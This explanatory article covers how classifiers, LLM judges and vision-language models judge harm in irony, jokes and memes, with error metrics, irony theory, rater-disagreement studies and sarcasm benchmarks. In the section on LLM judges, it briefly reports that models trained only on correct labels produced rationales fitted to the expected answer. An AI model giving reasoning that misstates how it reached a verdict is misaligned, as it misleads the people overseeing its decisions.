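# How Automated Systems Judge Harm in Irony, Humor and Memes

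## What automated harm judgment is, and how it can go wrong on a joke

Automated harm judgment is the use of software to decide whether content breaks a stated rule against harm, such as a rule on hate speech. Social media companies run it on posts, images and videos. AI developers run it on the messages people send to chatbots and on the chatbots' replies. It is one of their guardrails, a term for any training or filter meant to stop an AI system from producing harmful content or letting it through. The software can miss harmful content or flag harmless content. Irony, jokes and memes cause both errors because what the author means often differs from what the words or picture show.

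Automated systems now do much of this work. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes machine learning classifiers as the first line of moderation on almost all major platforms, while people mostly review edge cases and appeals or label training data. In March, Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would give more content enforcement to advanced AI systems and keep people for the highest-risk decisions. By June, AI already did half of the company's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). Meta wants that share to exceed 90% for some content formats by the end of the year, according to *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), which cites the Financial Times.

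How well the new systems handle humor is in dispute. Meta says they adapt to niche subcultures, code words and slang. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists sarcasm, humor and coded language as known weaknesses of large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots. The Board reviews Meta's moderation decisions and has had early, confidential access to the new system. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the systems often miss nuance. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be right, since the systems can improve on average across all content without getting better at judging jokes.

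### Irony, sarcasm, disparagement humor and memes

Irony is saying something while meaning something else, often the opposite, and expecting the audience to notice. Someone who says "lovely weather" during a downpour is being ironic. Sarcasm is irony aimed at a target, usually to criticize or mock, as when a manager tells a colleague who arrives late, "so good of you to join us."

The brain-imaging study *Uncover the Offensive Side of Disparagement Humor* defines disparagement humor as humor that gets a laugh by belittling a person or a social group. A mild example is the joke that an outgoing accountant is one who looks at *your* shoes while talking to you. The same joke can just as easily be told about other groups, including those that hate speech rules exist to protect.

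Here, a meme is an image with text that people copy and vary online. Its meaning depends on the image, the text and shared references. When a photograph of a collapsed birthday cake is captioned "Nailed it," the joke is that the caption boasts about an accident, so someone who saw only the caption or only the photograph would miss it.

None of these forms is harmful or harmless in itself. Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues (2026), in *Harm or Humor*, collected thousands of jokes in English and Arabic and had seven annotators sort them. "I have a fear of elevators. I'm taking steps to avoid it" counts as safe. Another joke, which likens a wife to treasure because finding her takes an accurate map and a shovel, counts as implicitly harmful. Implicit harm involves no slur or threat on the surface, so a reader must infer it from context or background knowledge. In this joke, the reader must infer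 that the wife has been buried.

Harmless jokes can have the opposite problem and look harmful. Suppose someone online complains about foreigners, and another user replies, "Oh sure, my dentist is Polish, better hide the silver." The reply mocks the prejudice, but without the complaint above it, it could be read as prejudiced. The words alone do not settle which is meant, and theories of irony differ on how people work it out.

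### How a trained classifier reaches a verdict

A classifier is a model trained to sort content into fixed categories, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. Its developers collect thousands of examples, label each one as safe or unsafe under a policy, and train the model until its scores match the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier never receives the policy text. The model has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones.

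This means a classifier can learn the wrong cues. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024. They found that the services often relied on group names, such as "black", to predict hate speech. A classifier that does this might flag the reply about the Polish dentist because it mentions a nationality, and pass the treasure joke because it names no such group.

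Hartmann and colleagues illustrate the process with a blog post that reaches a moderation service after a user report or a keyword match. The service returns a score of 0.74. This is above the platform's threshold of 0.65, so the post counts as potentially harmful, and the platform either deletes it or passes it to a human reviewer. The platform chooses the threshold, and a lower one catches more harm but also flags more harmless posts.

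Some platforms send human reviewers only the posts that score close to the threshold. This saves labor when the posts that are hard to judge are the ones that score near it. A hostile joke in polite words is hard to judge, but it may score 0.1, far below the threshold, and go through without review.

### How an LLM judge reaches a verdict

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted with a rule and asked whether content breaks it. The prompt may contain only the policy text, or also include examples of content that does and does not violate it; *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) shows both versions. A platform can change its rule by editing a sentence, whereas a classifier would need to be retrained on new labels.

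Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, set out the procedure as researchers at Meta apply it. The input *q* joins three pieces of text:

*q* = instruction + policy + content

From *q* the model generates a passage of reasoning, a label (violation or no violation) and a probability for that label. The system flags the content if

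P(violation | *q*) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. The developers tune τ on a set of labeled examples to reach the balance of errors they want. The judge therefore ends in a threshold, much as the classifier does. What differs is the material that goes in. The Meta template has slots for the account's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts, the sort of background that helps a person tell a satirist from a bigot.

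The probability a model assigns to its label is less informative than it looks. The reasoning usually contains a conclusion before the model produces the label, so the probabilities bunch near 0 and 1. On an ambiguous joke, a single run could give a probability near 0 or 1 even if ten runs would disagree on the label. Liu and colleagues therefore sample several passages of reasoning for the same content and average the results.

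The model's written reasoning also does not reliably show how it reached its label. A model may write "this is satire" even if the satire did not determine the label. When the Meta researchers rewarded a model only for correct labels, its explanations shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50, and it increasingly produced rationales fitted to the expected answer.

Writing a rule into the prompt does not guarantee that the model will follow it, either. Neumann and colleagues point out that the model developer's instructions take priority over a platform's policy. A platform could write an exemption for satire and still get verdicts that reflect the developer's idea of what is offensive.

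OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its policy-reading judge, gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the judge is slow and expensive to run on everything. For some kinds of content, the company therefore uses small, fast classifiers to select what to send to the judge. This is sensible, but if a classifier misses a joke that needs closer examination, the judge never evaluates it.

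### How a vision-language model reaches a verdict on a meme

A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text. To judge the cake meme, it must extract the words from the image, recognize a ruined cake, connect the two, and compare the combined meaning with a rule. In their prompt, Sharshar and colleagues instructed the model to understand the joke, combine the visual elements with any text in the image, and return a label of "harmful" or "non_harmful" with a brief explanation.

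A mistake at any step can spoil the verdict. With Arabic memes, the researchers suspect that some weaker models already fail at extracting and understanding the text. With English ones the trouble comes later. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, caught 88.5% of the explicitly harmful English memes and 49.7% of the implicitly harmful ones. (To check whether a model really combines picture and words, other researchers use benign confounders, harmless copies of hateful memes with only the image or only the text changed.)

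Part of that gap may come from the labeling rule rather than the models. The annotators' guideline counted a joke as harmful if it had sexual, violent, racial or similar themes "capable of causing discomfort". The prompt gave the models a narrower description, built around hate, harassment, graphic content and intent to demean. A model could therefore follow its prompt and still lose points on a meme that is merely uncomfortable. The gap between explicit and implicit harm is too wide to dismiss for this reason. But the 49.7% is a score against these annotators under this guideline, and a different group using a different rule would have produced a different number.

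### Counting the errors

A false positive is harmless content that the system marks as harmful, and a false negative is harmful content that it passes as safe. The other measures summarize how many of each there are.

In an invented example, a platform receives 10,000 posts, of which 200 are harmful. *Recall* is the share of harmful posts that the system catches, so at 80% recall it catches 160 and misses 40. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless posts that it flags, so at 2% it wrongly flags 196 of the 9,800 harmless posts.

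*Precision* is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful. Here it is 160 out of 356, or 45%. Most of the flags are wrong, even though the false-positive rate sounds small, because harmless posts far outnumber harmful ones. If half of the posts were harmful, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 98%. Many test sets are close to half harmful, so precision measured on them is a poor guide to precision on a real platform.

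*F1* combines precision and recall into one number, which is high only when both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 0.58 for the harmful posts. For the harmless posts it is 0.99, because nearly all of them pass. *Macro-F1* is the average of the two scores, 0.78, and counts each class equally however few posts it has.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor guide in such a case. The system in the example is 97.6% accurate, but a system that flagged nothing would be 98% accurate. LLaVA-NeXT, an open model that Sharshar and colleagues tested on 3,701 English memes, caught none of the harmful ones but still had 61.8% accuracy, because 2,286 of the memes (61.8%) were safe. The failure is visible in its macro-F1 of 38.2%.

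*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on the threshold, so a system with a good AUROC can still perform poorly in use. On ToxiGen, a set of mostly implicit hate speech, Hartmann and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.83 for Perspective, a scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Its scores put the texts in a fairly good order, but at the threshold they applied, it missed 75.4% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones.

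Now suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 invented posts are jokes and 40 of those jokes are harmful. The system does worse on jokes, with a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

| | All posts | Jokes | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Harmful | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| Caught | 160 | 20 | 140 |
| Missed | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrongly flagged | 196 | 48 | 148 |
| Recall | 80% | 50% | 87.5% |
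| False-positive rate | 2% | 5% | 1.7% |
| Precision | 45% | 29% | 49% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

Jokes make up a tenth of the posts but account for a fifth of the harm, half of the misses, and about a quarter of the wrong flags. The overall column doesn't show this, and its figures can improve without any progress on humor. If recall on everything else rose to 95%, overall recall would rise from 80% to 86% while the system still missed half of the harmful jokes.

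The figures in the joke column are made up, and three questions bear on the real ones. The first is whether the gap closes as models get larger. The second is how often a framing flip occurs, meaning that the system changes its verdict when a joke is added to or removed from the same underlying claim. The third is whether people deliberately use humor to get past moderation. If they do, the number of harmful jokes could rise above the 40 in the table, because anyone who learns that half of them get through has a reason to write more.

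## Why the same words can be harmful or harmless: theory and human disagreement

Philosophers and linguists have three main accounts of how a reader recognizes irony, such as the irony in the reply about the Polish dentist. The accounts differ on what the reader must know beyond the words.

### Three accounts of irony

The philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) starts from the idea that people in a conversation expect each other to cooperate, partly by following the maxim of Quality, which forbids saying what you believe to be false. A liar breaks this maxim and hopes nobody notices, whereas an ironist *flouts* it, breaking it so openly that the listener will notice. The listener can then infer that the speaker neither believes the statement nor means to deceive anyone, and so must want to convey something else, most obviously the opposite.

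To read the dentist reply this way, someone has to know that its author doesn't think Poles steal. The reply itself doesn't provide that information, and a reader who shares the prejudice may see no flouting.

Grice later noticed a gap in this account. If someone points at a car with a smashed window and says that all its windows are intact, the remark is blatantly false, but it is baffling rather than ironic. Grice concluded that irony must also express an attitude. Popa-Wyatt (2014) likewise objects that Gricean accounts in general leave out the mockery, scorn or teasing. The opposite of the dentist reply is roughly "no need to hide the silver," which is true, but the speaker's aim is to ridicule the person who complained about foreigners.

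Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson made that attitude central to their account of irony in 1981. In their view, an ironist echoes someone else's thought. *The pragmatics of verbal irony* (Wilson, 2006) describes the ironist as tacitly dissociating herself from that thought. The reader therefore has to identify the thought and whose it is. In the dentist reply, it belongs to whoever wrote the complaint above.

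Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber (1984) tested this account in *Test of the Mention Theory of Irony*. It predicts that irony needs earlier material to echo, which the traditional theory does not require. They gave readers short anecdotes with and without such material, and the results favored the echo account. The test is less decisive than it sounds, because Sperber and Wilson also allow an ironist to echo a common hope or a stereotype that nobody present has voiced, and a determined reader can find an echo of that kind in almost anything.

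*On the pretense theory of irony* (Clark and Gerrig, 1984) gives the third account, in which the speaker pretends to be a person with poor judgment talking to an uninitiated audience, and intends the real audience to recognize the pretense. To understand the dentist reply, a reader must recognize that its author is only pretending to be a suspicious bigot. Wilson notes that some theorists consider echo and pretense impossible to tell apart, and others have combined them.

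The two theories suggest different places for moderators to look. An echo is easiest to spot in the conversation above a post, and a pretense from the author's other posts or a profile that advertises satire. A moderator who sees only the post has none of this context.

Recognizing irony also doesn't settle whether a post is harmful. Suppose someone comments under a news report about a burglary, "So grateful to our new neighbors for enriching the area again." The comment is ironic on all three accounts, and it is hostile. The commenter echoes people who welcome immigrants, both to mock those people and to blame immigrants for the crime. A system that detected irony perfectly would still have to identify whose view the commenter was mocking.

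### What a reader needs in order to get a joke

Many jokes contain no irony, and theories of humor explain them in other ways. Incongruity theories trace humor to a mismatch between what people expect and what they get. The linguist Victor Raskin made this idea more precise in *Semantic Mechanisms of Humor* (1985). In his theory, the text of a joke fits, at least partly, two scripts that are opposed in some way. A script is what people know about a familiar kind of situation, such as visiting a doctor.

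In the elevator joke, "taking steps" fits both tackling a fear and climbing the stairs. In the joke about the wife and the treasure, the map and shovel fit both hunting for treasure and disposing of a body. To get either joke, a reader must know both scripts and connect each to the words.

These two jokes have the same structure, but Sharshar and colleagues' annotators counted one as safe and the other as harmful. Script opposition therefore explains how a joke works but is little help in judging whether it is harmful. Raskin and Salvatore Attardo later listed a joke's target as a separate component, which a joke can lack.

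In *Benign Violations* (2010), Peter McGraw and Caleb Warren propose that people find something funny when they see it as a violation of how things ought to be and, at the same time, as benign. A violation can seem benign because another norm permits it, because the person doesn't care much about the norm it breaks, or because the event feels distant. In one of their experiments, participants read about a church that raffled off a Hummer, and people who didn't attend church were more likely than churchgoers to find it funny.

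On this account, a reader must know which norm a joke breaks and what makes it safe to break here. An insult between old friends is safe because both know they are friends, but a stranger sees only the insult. The account also gives a reason to expect disagreement, since what is distant for one reader may affect another personally. Its weakness is that "violation" is so broad that, once people have laughed, one can usually find some norm the joke broke.

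### Poe's law and the limit of text

In 2005 Nathan Poe wrote in an online debate about creationism that, without a winking smiley or some other obvious sign, any parody of a creationist would fool somebody. People now call this Poe's law and apply it to extreme views in general. Clark and Gerrig's account suggests that it holds because audiences see through a pretense when nobody could seriously talk that way, but not when real people do.

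Readers can also make the opposite mistake and take a sincere extremist for a parodist. Poe's law is an adage rather than a measured result, but simple arithmetic shows the limit behind it.

In an invented example, people post the same caption 100 times, 30 times with hostile intent and 70 times without. A system that receives only the caption gets the same input every time. If it passes every post, it makes 30 errors, and if it flags every post, it makes 70. Flagging a random share of the posts doesn't help, because each flag is more likely to be wrong than right, so the system can't do better than 30 errors.

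Now suppose that the system can also see the conversation above each post, and that this context separates the posts into two groups.

| What the system sees | Posts | Hostile | Best verdict | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 100 | 30 | Pass | 30 missed |
| Caption in friendly context | 60 | 3 | Pass | 3 missed |
| Caption in hostile context | 40 | 27 | Flag | 13 wrongly flagged |

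The errors fall from 30 to 16. In general, if context *c* accompanies *n* posts and a share *p* of them are hostile, the fewest possible errors are

errors = Σ *n*(*c*) × min(*p*(*c*), 1 − *p*(*c*))

In this example, the minimum is 60 × 0.05 + 40 × 0.325 = 16 errors. Extra context can never raise the minimum, because a system can always ignore it. With the caption alone, even a larger model can't get below 30 errors. It can only improve on a smaller model by making better use of the context or of clues in the caption that the smaller model misses. Real posts do contain such clues, since few people use exactly the same words, picture and emoji, so the minimum for the caption alone is usually lower than in the example.

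The two totals also don't show that context changes the kind of error the system makes. Without context, it misses 30 hostile posts and flags nothing harmless, while with context it misses 3 and wrongly flags 13. If a platform considers one wrongful flag as bad as *w* misses, the errors made with context are equivalent to 3 + 13*w* misses, which is below 30 only if *w* is less than about 2.1. If *w* is higher, the platform would do better to pass everything.

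### Intent and effect

Knowing every author's intention would not be enough for a system to judge harm. Someone can tell the treasure joke at a work dinner just because they like puns, and still upset a colleague whose former husband threatened her. A joke meant to hurt can also bother no one. Rules about intent therefore need different evidence from rules about effect, and some researchers now label intent and effect separately.

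A joke can also affect people who enjoy it. The best-known account of how is Thomas Ford and Mark Ferguson's *prejudiced norm theory*, published in 2004. According to the theory, disparagement humor invites listeners to treat discrimination lightly. Those who accept the invitation drop their usual critical attitude and come to feel that the people around them find it acceptable to treat the targeted group badly. Prejudiced listeners accept more readily, because fear of disapproval ordinarily holds them back. They then tolerate discrimination more, or practice it. The theory is about how jokes loosen the restraints on existing prejudice, not whether they create it.

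Ford had already tested part of this in 2000. Participants read sexist jokes, sexist statements without humor, or neutral jokes, and then judged a story about a sexist incident. Those who scored high on hostile sexism, a measure of antagonism toward women, were more tolerant of the incident after the sexist jokes than after the statements or the neutral jokes. The comparison with plain statements separates the effect of the joke from the effect of the sexist content.

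Ford and three colleagues studied behavior rather than opinions in *More Than "Just a Joke"* (2008). In one experiment, men high in hostile sexism said they would donate less to a women's organization after reading sexist jokes than after reading sexist statements or neutral jokes. In another, men watched comedy clips, then decided how to divide budget cuts among student organizations. After sexist clips, those high in hostile sexism cut more from a women's group, and their belief that other participants would approve helped explain the difference.

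Other experiments narrow the claim. In 1999, James Olson, Gregory Maio and Karen Hobden tested whether exposure to disparaging jokes changed people's stereotypes and attitudes, and found largely null effects. This fits a theory that jokes loosen people's restraint, but such a theory doesn't support the idea that jokes change people's beliefs. Ford and other colleagues found in 2014 that whether jokes release prejudice depends on the target. Jokes about Muslims or gay people did, while jokes about terrorists or racists did not, presumably because people already feel free to express hostility toward terrorists and racists.

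The evidence has weaknesses, too. The effect appears mainly among people who are already hostile, and detecting a difference between subgroups takes much larger samples than detecting an average effect. The experiments, often done with students, measured responses shortly after a few jokes. They make it plausible that a joke told without malice can do harm, but they don't show how much harm a feed full of such jokes does over a year. If the theory is right, the harm also depends on who is listening, which a moderation system rarely has information about.

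### How far people agree

If readers supply so much of the meaning themselves, they should often disagree, and researchers have measured how often. Raw agreement can mislead here. Suppose two people each call 25 out of 100 replies ironic and give the same label to 80 of them. By chance alone they would agree on 62.5% (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

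For these two people it is (0.8 − 0.625) / 0.375, or 0.47. *Krippendorff's alpha* uses the same idea but also handles many raters, missing ratings and graded scales. On both measures, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues (2023) recruited raters from Australia, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States for their irony collection, *EPIC*. The final 74 raters read 3,000 pairs of posts and replies from Twitter and Reddit and judged whether each reply was ironic, with about five raters per pair. At least one rater disagreed with the others on 2,010 replies (67%). Of the 2,784 replies with more than four ratings, 868 (31%) had at least two votes on each side. The raters could see the original post, but that context was often not enough for them to agree.

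Frenda and colleagues then compared each rater with the majority. The average kappa was 0.49 for White raters and 0.41 for Asian raters, a statistically significant difference. The averages for Irish and Indian raters were 0.50 and 0.41, but that difference narrowly missed significance. All these figures are somewhat inflated because each person's own vote counts toward the majority.

To compare ages and countries, the researchers trained a separate language model on each group's labels and checked how often the models agreed about the same replies. Models for different countries agreed on 88% to 97% of replies, while models for people over 58 and people aged 26 to 41 agreed on only 71%. Age seems to matter more than nationality, but the oldest group had just three members, so the result could reflect those individuals and a small training set. Models trained on different halves of one group's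 labels would also disagree somewhat, and without that baseline it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from age.

MultiPICo extends the same design to nine languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Dutch. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), which describes a competition on learning from disagreement, counts 18,778 exchanges in it and 94,342 labels from 506 people. The dataset keeps every rater's label along with details such as age, gender and ethnicity, so researchers can study the split itself. The number of raters per exchange ranges from 2 to 21, which complicates comparisons, since a larger panel has more chances to include a dissenter. (These are readers' labels. For sarcasm, the author's own label can differ.)

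People also disagree about what is harmful. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) reports dissent rates of 69% for a hate speech dataset and 46% for a dataset of abuse directed at chatbots, with only about three raters per item in each. A moderator judging a hostile joke therefore has to decide what the joke means and whether that meaning breaks the rule, and both answers are uncertain.

HaHackathon, a competition on detecting humor and offense, used much larger panels. For *SemEval-2021 Task 7*, Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2021) took 8,000 texts from Twitter and 2,000 from a collection of short jokes, and had 20 Americans aged 18 to 70 rate each one. Half of the 2,000 jokes made fun of a group that hate speech often targets, and the other half mentioned such a group without making fun of it.

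| Question | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Is the text meant to be humorous? | 0.736 |
| How funny is it? | 0.124 |
| How offensive is it? | 0.518 |

Raters mostly agreed on whether a text was a joke but barely agreed on how funny it was. The organizers raised agreement on the first question by replacing raters who recognized fewer than 60% of the ready-made jokes. Agreement on offense was in between, but it was measured on all 10,000 texts, including many bland tweets that are easy to agree on. Of these texts, 5,754 were offensive to at least one rater, so a rule against anything that offends anyone would remove more than half of them.

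The organizers also asked teams to predict which jokes would divide the raters. They counted a joke as controversial if its funniness ratings varied more than those of the median joke. Calling every joke controversial would have scored an F1 of 0.624. Five of the leading teams got exactly that score, and the winning team got 0.630. The teams' systems were small by today's standards, so the results are weak evidence about current models, but they suggest that the text contained few easy clues to how raters would split.

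Offense and amusement were only weakly related. In a later analysis of the same ratings, Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Take it Personally*, found a correlation of −0.13 between how funny and how generally offensive people found a joke, and −0.19 between how funny they found it and how much it offended them personally. If McGraw and Warren are right, a weak correlation is roughly what one would expect, since a joke needs some violation to be funny but stops being funny when there is too much. But the correlation would also be weak if offense and amusement were largely unrelated.

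Age and gender probably explain only part of the remaining disagreement. In the HaHackathon ratings, women and older people tended to give higher offense scores, but the typical difference was small. Men's average general offense score was higher than women's for about 47% of the texts. The researchers also gave examples from the texts with the largest gaps. One joke begins "I help blind kids" and then explains that "blind" is a verb. Women gave it an average of 2.2 for offense and men 0.17. For a pun about a Jewish pirate, men gave the higher score, 2.1 against 1.0.

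The direction of these differences also varies. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, analyzed 1,000 offensiveness ratings of Reddit comments and found that men gave higher ratings than women on average, 1.77 against 1.58 on a five-point scale. Raters under 30 gave the maximum score to "Women's studies is dumb though, stop defending your degree?", while most aged 50 and above gave it the minimum. The effects of age and gender depend on the material, so a platform can't correct for them with a fixed adjustment.

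### What counts as the correct label

Researchers usually turn such ratings into a single label by majority vote and treat it as the truth. Supporters of *perspectivist* labeling object that this throws away information about how people read the text. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a weak version from a strong one. Weak perspectivism collects several labels but eventually combines them into one, while strong perspectivism keeps every label through training and evaluation.

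Some of the disagreement may be error. Raters get tired, misread, or click quickly because they are paid by the task. Frenda and colleagues accept that some random noise may remain in their data. Their attention checks were light. Each rater saw only about two checks per 200 questions and needed to get half of them right to pass.

As a rough calculation, suppose that every reply in EPIC had one clear answer and that each rater independently got it wrong 20% of the time. In panels of five, at least one person would dissent on 67% of the replies, the same share that Frenda and colleagues found. That figure on its own therefore doesn't prove that people hold different perspectives.

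An error rate of 20% may be too high, though. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a finding that annotators give inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If one person's two answers to the same yes-or-no question differ that often, the error rate is about 15%, because 2 × 0.146 × (1 − 0.146) is 0.25. Errors at that rate would produce at least one dissenter on 55% of the replies, and at least two votes on each side for 16% of them. The actual share of these close splits is 31%, about twice as high.

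So error could plausibly explain many of the lone dissenters but only about half of the close splits. This estimate is crude, since it uses an error rate from other tasks and treats errors as evenly spread. It may also overstate the role of error, because someone who changes their answer may be torn over an ambiguous reply rather than careless. The best way to find out would be to ask the same people again and have them explain their answers. Xu and Jurgens similarly distinguish random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn.

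Even when readers really disagree about a joke, some readings can be better than others. Whether a judgment is correct is only clear once someone has specified the question, the rule and, for questions about effects, the audience. If the question is what the author meant, readings that conflict with the author's intention are wrong, however many readers share them. If the question is how the audience took the joke, the answer is the range of their reactions. If the question is whether the joke breaks a platform's rule, reviewers can agree on the verdict while disagreeing about whether the joke is funny.

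The choice of audience matters most when a joke targets a minority. Sarumi and colleagues used tweets about Brexit and immigration that had been rated for hate speech by three Muslims or immigrants and three researchers with a Western background. Agreement among the six was low, with an alpha of 0.35. If raters split along group lines, a panel like this would be tied, and on a panel that mirrored the general population, the people the tweets target would usually be outvoted. Counting votes can't show whether that is fair. Xu and Jurgens observe that fairness researchers in this area mostly describe differences between groups without specifying how a system should treat them.

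Using an LLM judge doesn't avoid the choice. Mehrotra and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to rate the Reddit comments and used its ratings to estimate how offensive each age group found them. The resulting confidence intervals were meant to contain the group's actual average 90% of the time, but did so only 11.7% of the time. Telling the model to adopt a demographic persona raised this to 13.3%, and giving it a few labeled examples raised it to 53.3%. When Sarumi and colleagues gave an older model, Llama 2, different personas, the ratings it produced agreed with one another far more than the human raters' did. A platform that asks a model to play a panel of different readers may therefore get nearly the same opinion from each.

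Disagreement also limits how well any system can score on a test with a single label per item. Suppose 60% of all readers would call a certain reply ironic. The majority of a random panel of five would still vote "not ironic" about 32% of the time. A system that always gave the view of most readers would then be marked wrong on nearly a third of such replies, even though it hadn't misread them.

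## Sarcasm and irony benchmarks: what they measure and what the scores mean

A benchmark is a set of test items with known answers, called labels. For sarcasm and irony, researchers have taken the labels from tags that authors add when posting, from outside readers, and from authors' later reports of what they meant. Each source introduces its own errors, and a high score shows only that a system reproduces the labels from that source.

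### Where the labels come from

Some Twitter users add #sarcasm to a sarcastic tweet, and some Reddit users end a sarcastic comment with "/s". Researchers can collect such posts in bulk, delete the mark, and use the remaining text as examples of sarcasm. Joshi, Bhattacharyya and Carman (2016) explain in *Automatic Sarcasm Detection* that the hashtag is useful as a label because it comes from the author, the only person who can determine whether a tweet was sarcastic.

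The mark can also mislead, as in "#sarcasm is popular among teens," where it only names the topic. Unmarked sarcasm is a bigger problem. Khodak, Saunshi and Vodrahalli (2017), in *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm*, describe SARC, a collection of 533 million Reddit comments, 1.34 million of them marked "/s". They read 500 marked and 500 unmarked comments in context. About 1% of the marked comments used "/s" for something other than sarcasm, and 2% of the unmarked ones were clearly sarcastic.

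Only 0.25% of the comments in SARC carry the mark. If 2% of the unmarked comments are sarcastic throughout the corpus, people left about eight sarcastic comments unmarked for each one they marked, even though the researchers kept only commenters who had already used the mark. The estimate rests on about ten comments, so the true ratio could be half or nearly double that.

Sarcasm marked with a hashtag such as #sarcasm may also be unusual. People have most reason to add a mark when strangers might miss the joke, and little reason when the joke is obvious or the audience knows them. *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) collected 777 sarcastic tweets directly from the people who wrote them, and none contained such a hashtag.

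Outside readers can label any post, with or without a sarcasm hashtag, but they have to guess what its author meant. Oprea and Magdy looked at an older collection in which readers had judged tweets after researchers removed the hashtags. Of 831 tweets that originally had a sarcasm hashtag, the readers labeled 486 (58%) as not sarcastic. Some of those hashtags were probably misleading, but other tweets may have been sarcastic even though nobody could tell from the text.

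For their own dataset, Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users for links to one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had posted. The users also had to explain the sarcasm and rephrase the tweet plainly. One tweet thanked a writer for being "so entertaining" at a book signing. Its author explained that the writer had berated them there and accused them of lying about a trip to Singapore. A reader who wasn't at the signing would have little reason to doubt that the thanks were sincere.

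This method comes closest to the author's intention, but it has its own errors. People choose which tweets to submit, may misremember what they meant, and use the word "sarcastic" loosely. A linguist sorted the 777 tweets and classed only 324 as sarcasm in the narrow sense of contradicting the facts to criticize someone. Another 245 were irony without obvious criticism, and the rest were satire, exaggeration, understatement or rhetorical questions.

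Oprea and Magdy then had three outside readers judge each of 459 test tweets and took the majority view. The readers missed 26 of the 87 tweets that their authors had labeled sarcastic. Of the 111 tweets the readers called sarcastic, 50 (45%) did not have that label from their authors. The readers' F1 against the authors' labels was 0.616. A system that scored 0.9 against readers' labels could therefore still be wrong about many authors' intentions.

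### How to read an F1 score for sarcasm

F1 depends on how common sarcasm is in the test set, so scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare. A system that calls every item sarcastic has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share *p* of items that are sarcastic. Its F1 is therefore

F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

This gives a baseline that any useful system should beat. The table compares it with the best scores the original papers report for the sarcastic or ironic class.

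| Benchmark | Source of labels | Sarcastic or ironic share of test | F1 if everything is flagged | Best original F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2018 Task 3 | Readers, after a hashtag search | 40% | 0.57 | 0.705 |
| iSarcasm | Authors, looking back | 19% | 0.32 | 0.364 |
| iSarcasmEval, English | Authors | 14% | 0.25 | 0.605 |
| iSarcasmEval, Arabic | Authors | 14% | 0.25 | 0.563 |

Van Hee, Lefever and Hoste, in *SemEval-2018 Task 3* (2018), collected 3,000 tweets with the hashtags #irony, #sarcasm or #not for the irony task in SemEval, a series of competitions for language-processing systems. Three linguistics students checked the tweets and judged 604 to be not ironic or not clearly so. The organizers added 1,792 non-ironic tweets to balance the two classes, bringing the total to 4,792. They then dropped test tweets that nobody could understand without more context, leaving 784 in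 the test set. Removing these tweets makes the labels more reliable but excludes the posts that give moderators the most trouble.

Forty-three teams took part. The best official F1 of 0.705 was well above the floor, but a simple system based only on which words a tweet contained scored 0.589. A second task asked for the type of irony. The winning system had an F1 of 0.697 on tweets that set a positive phrase against something unpleasant, such as "I love waking up with migraines," but only 0.114 on other verbal irony. The reply about the Polish dentist is probably closer to this second group, since no positive word in it contrasts with a negative one.

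On iSarcasm, Oprea and Magdy tested seven neural models of kinds that had reached F1 scores of up to 0.874 on older datasets. The best scored 0.364. Part of the drop occurs because sarcastic tweets are a minority of the test set, which lowers F1. The best model's precision and recall imply that it flagged 69 of the 87 sarcastic tweets and about 60% of the others. On a test set that was half sarcastic, the same rates would give an F1 of 0.66, slightly below the 0.67 from flagging every tweet. The outside readers' F1 would rise from 0.616 to 0.76. The model was therefore poor at detecting intended sarcasm, but the gap between 0.874 and 0.364 exaggerates how much worse it did than on the older tests.

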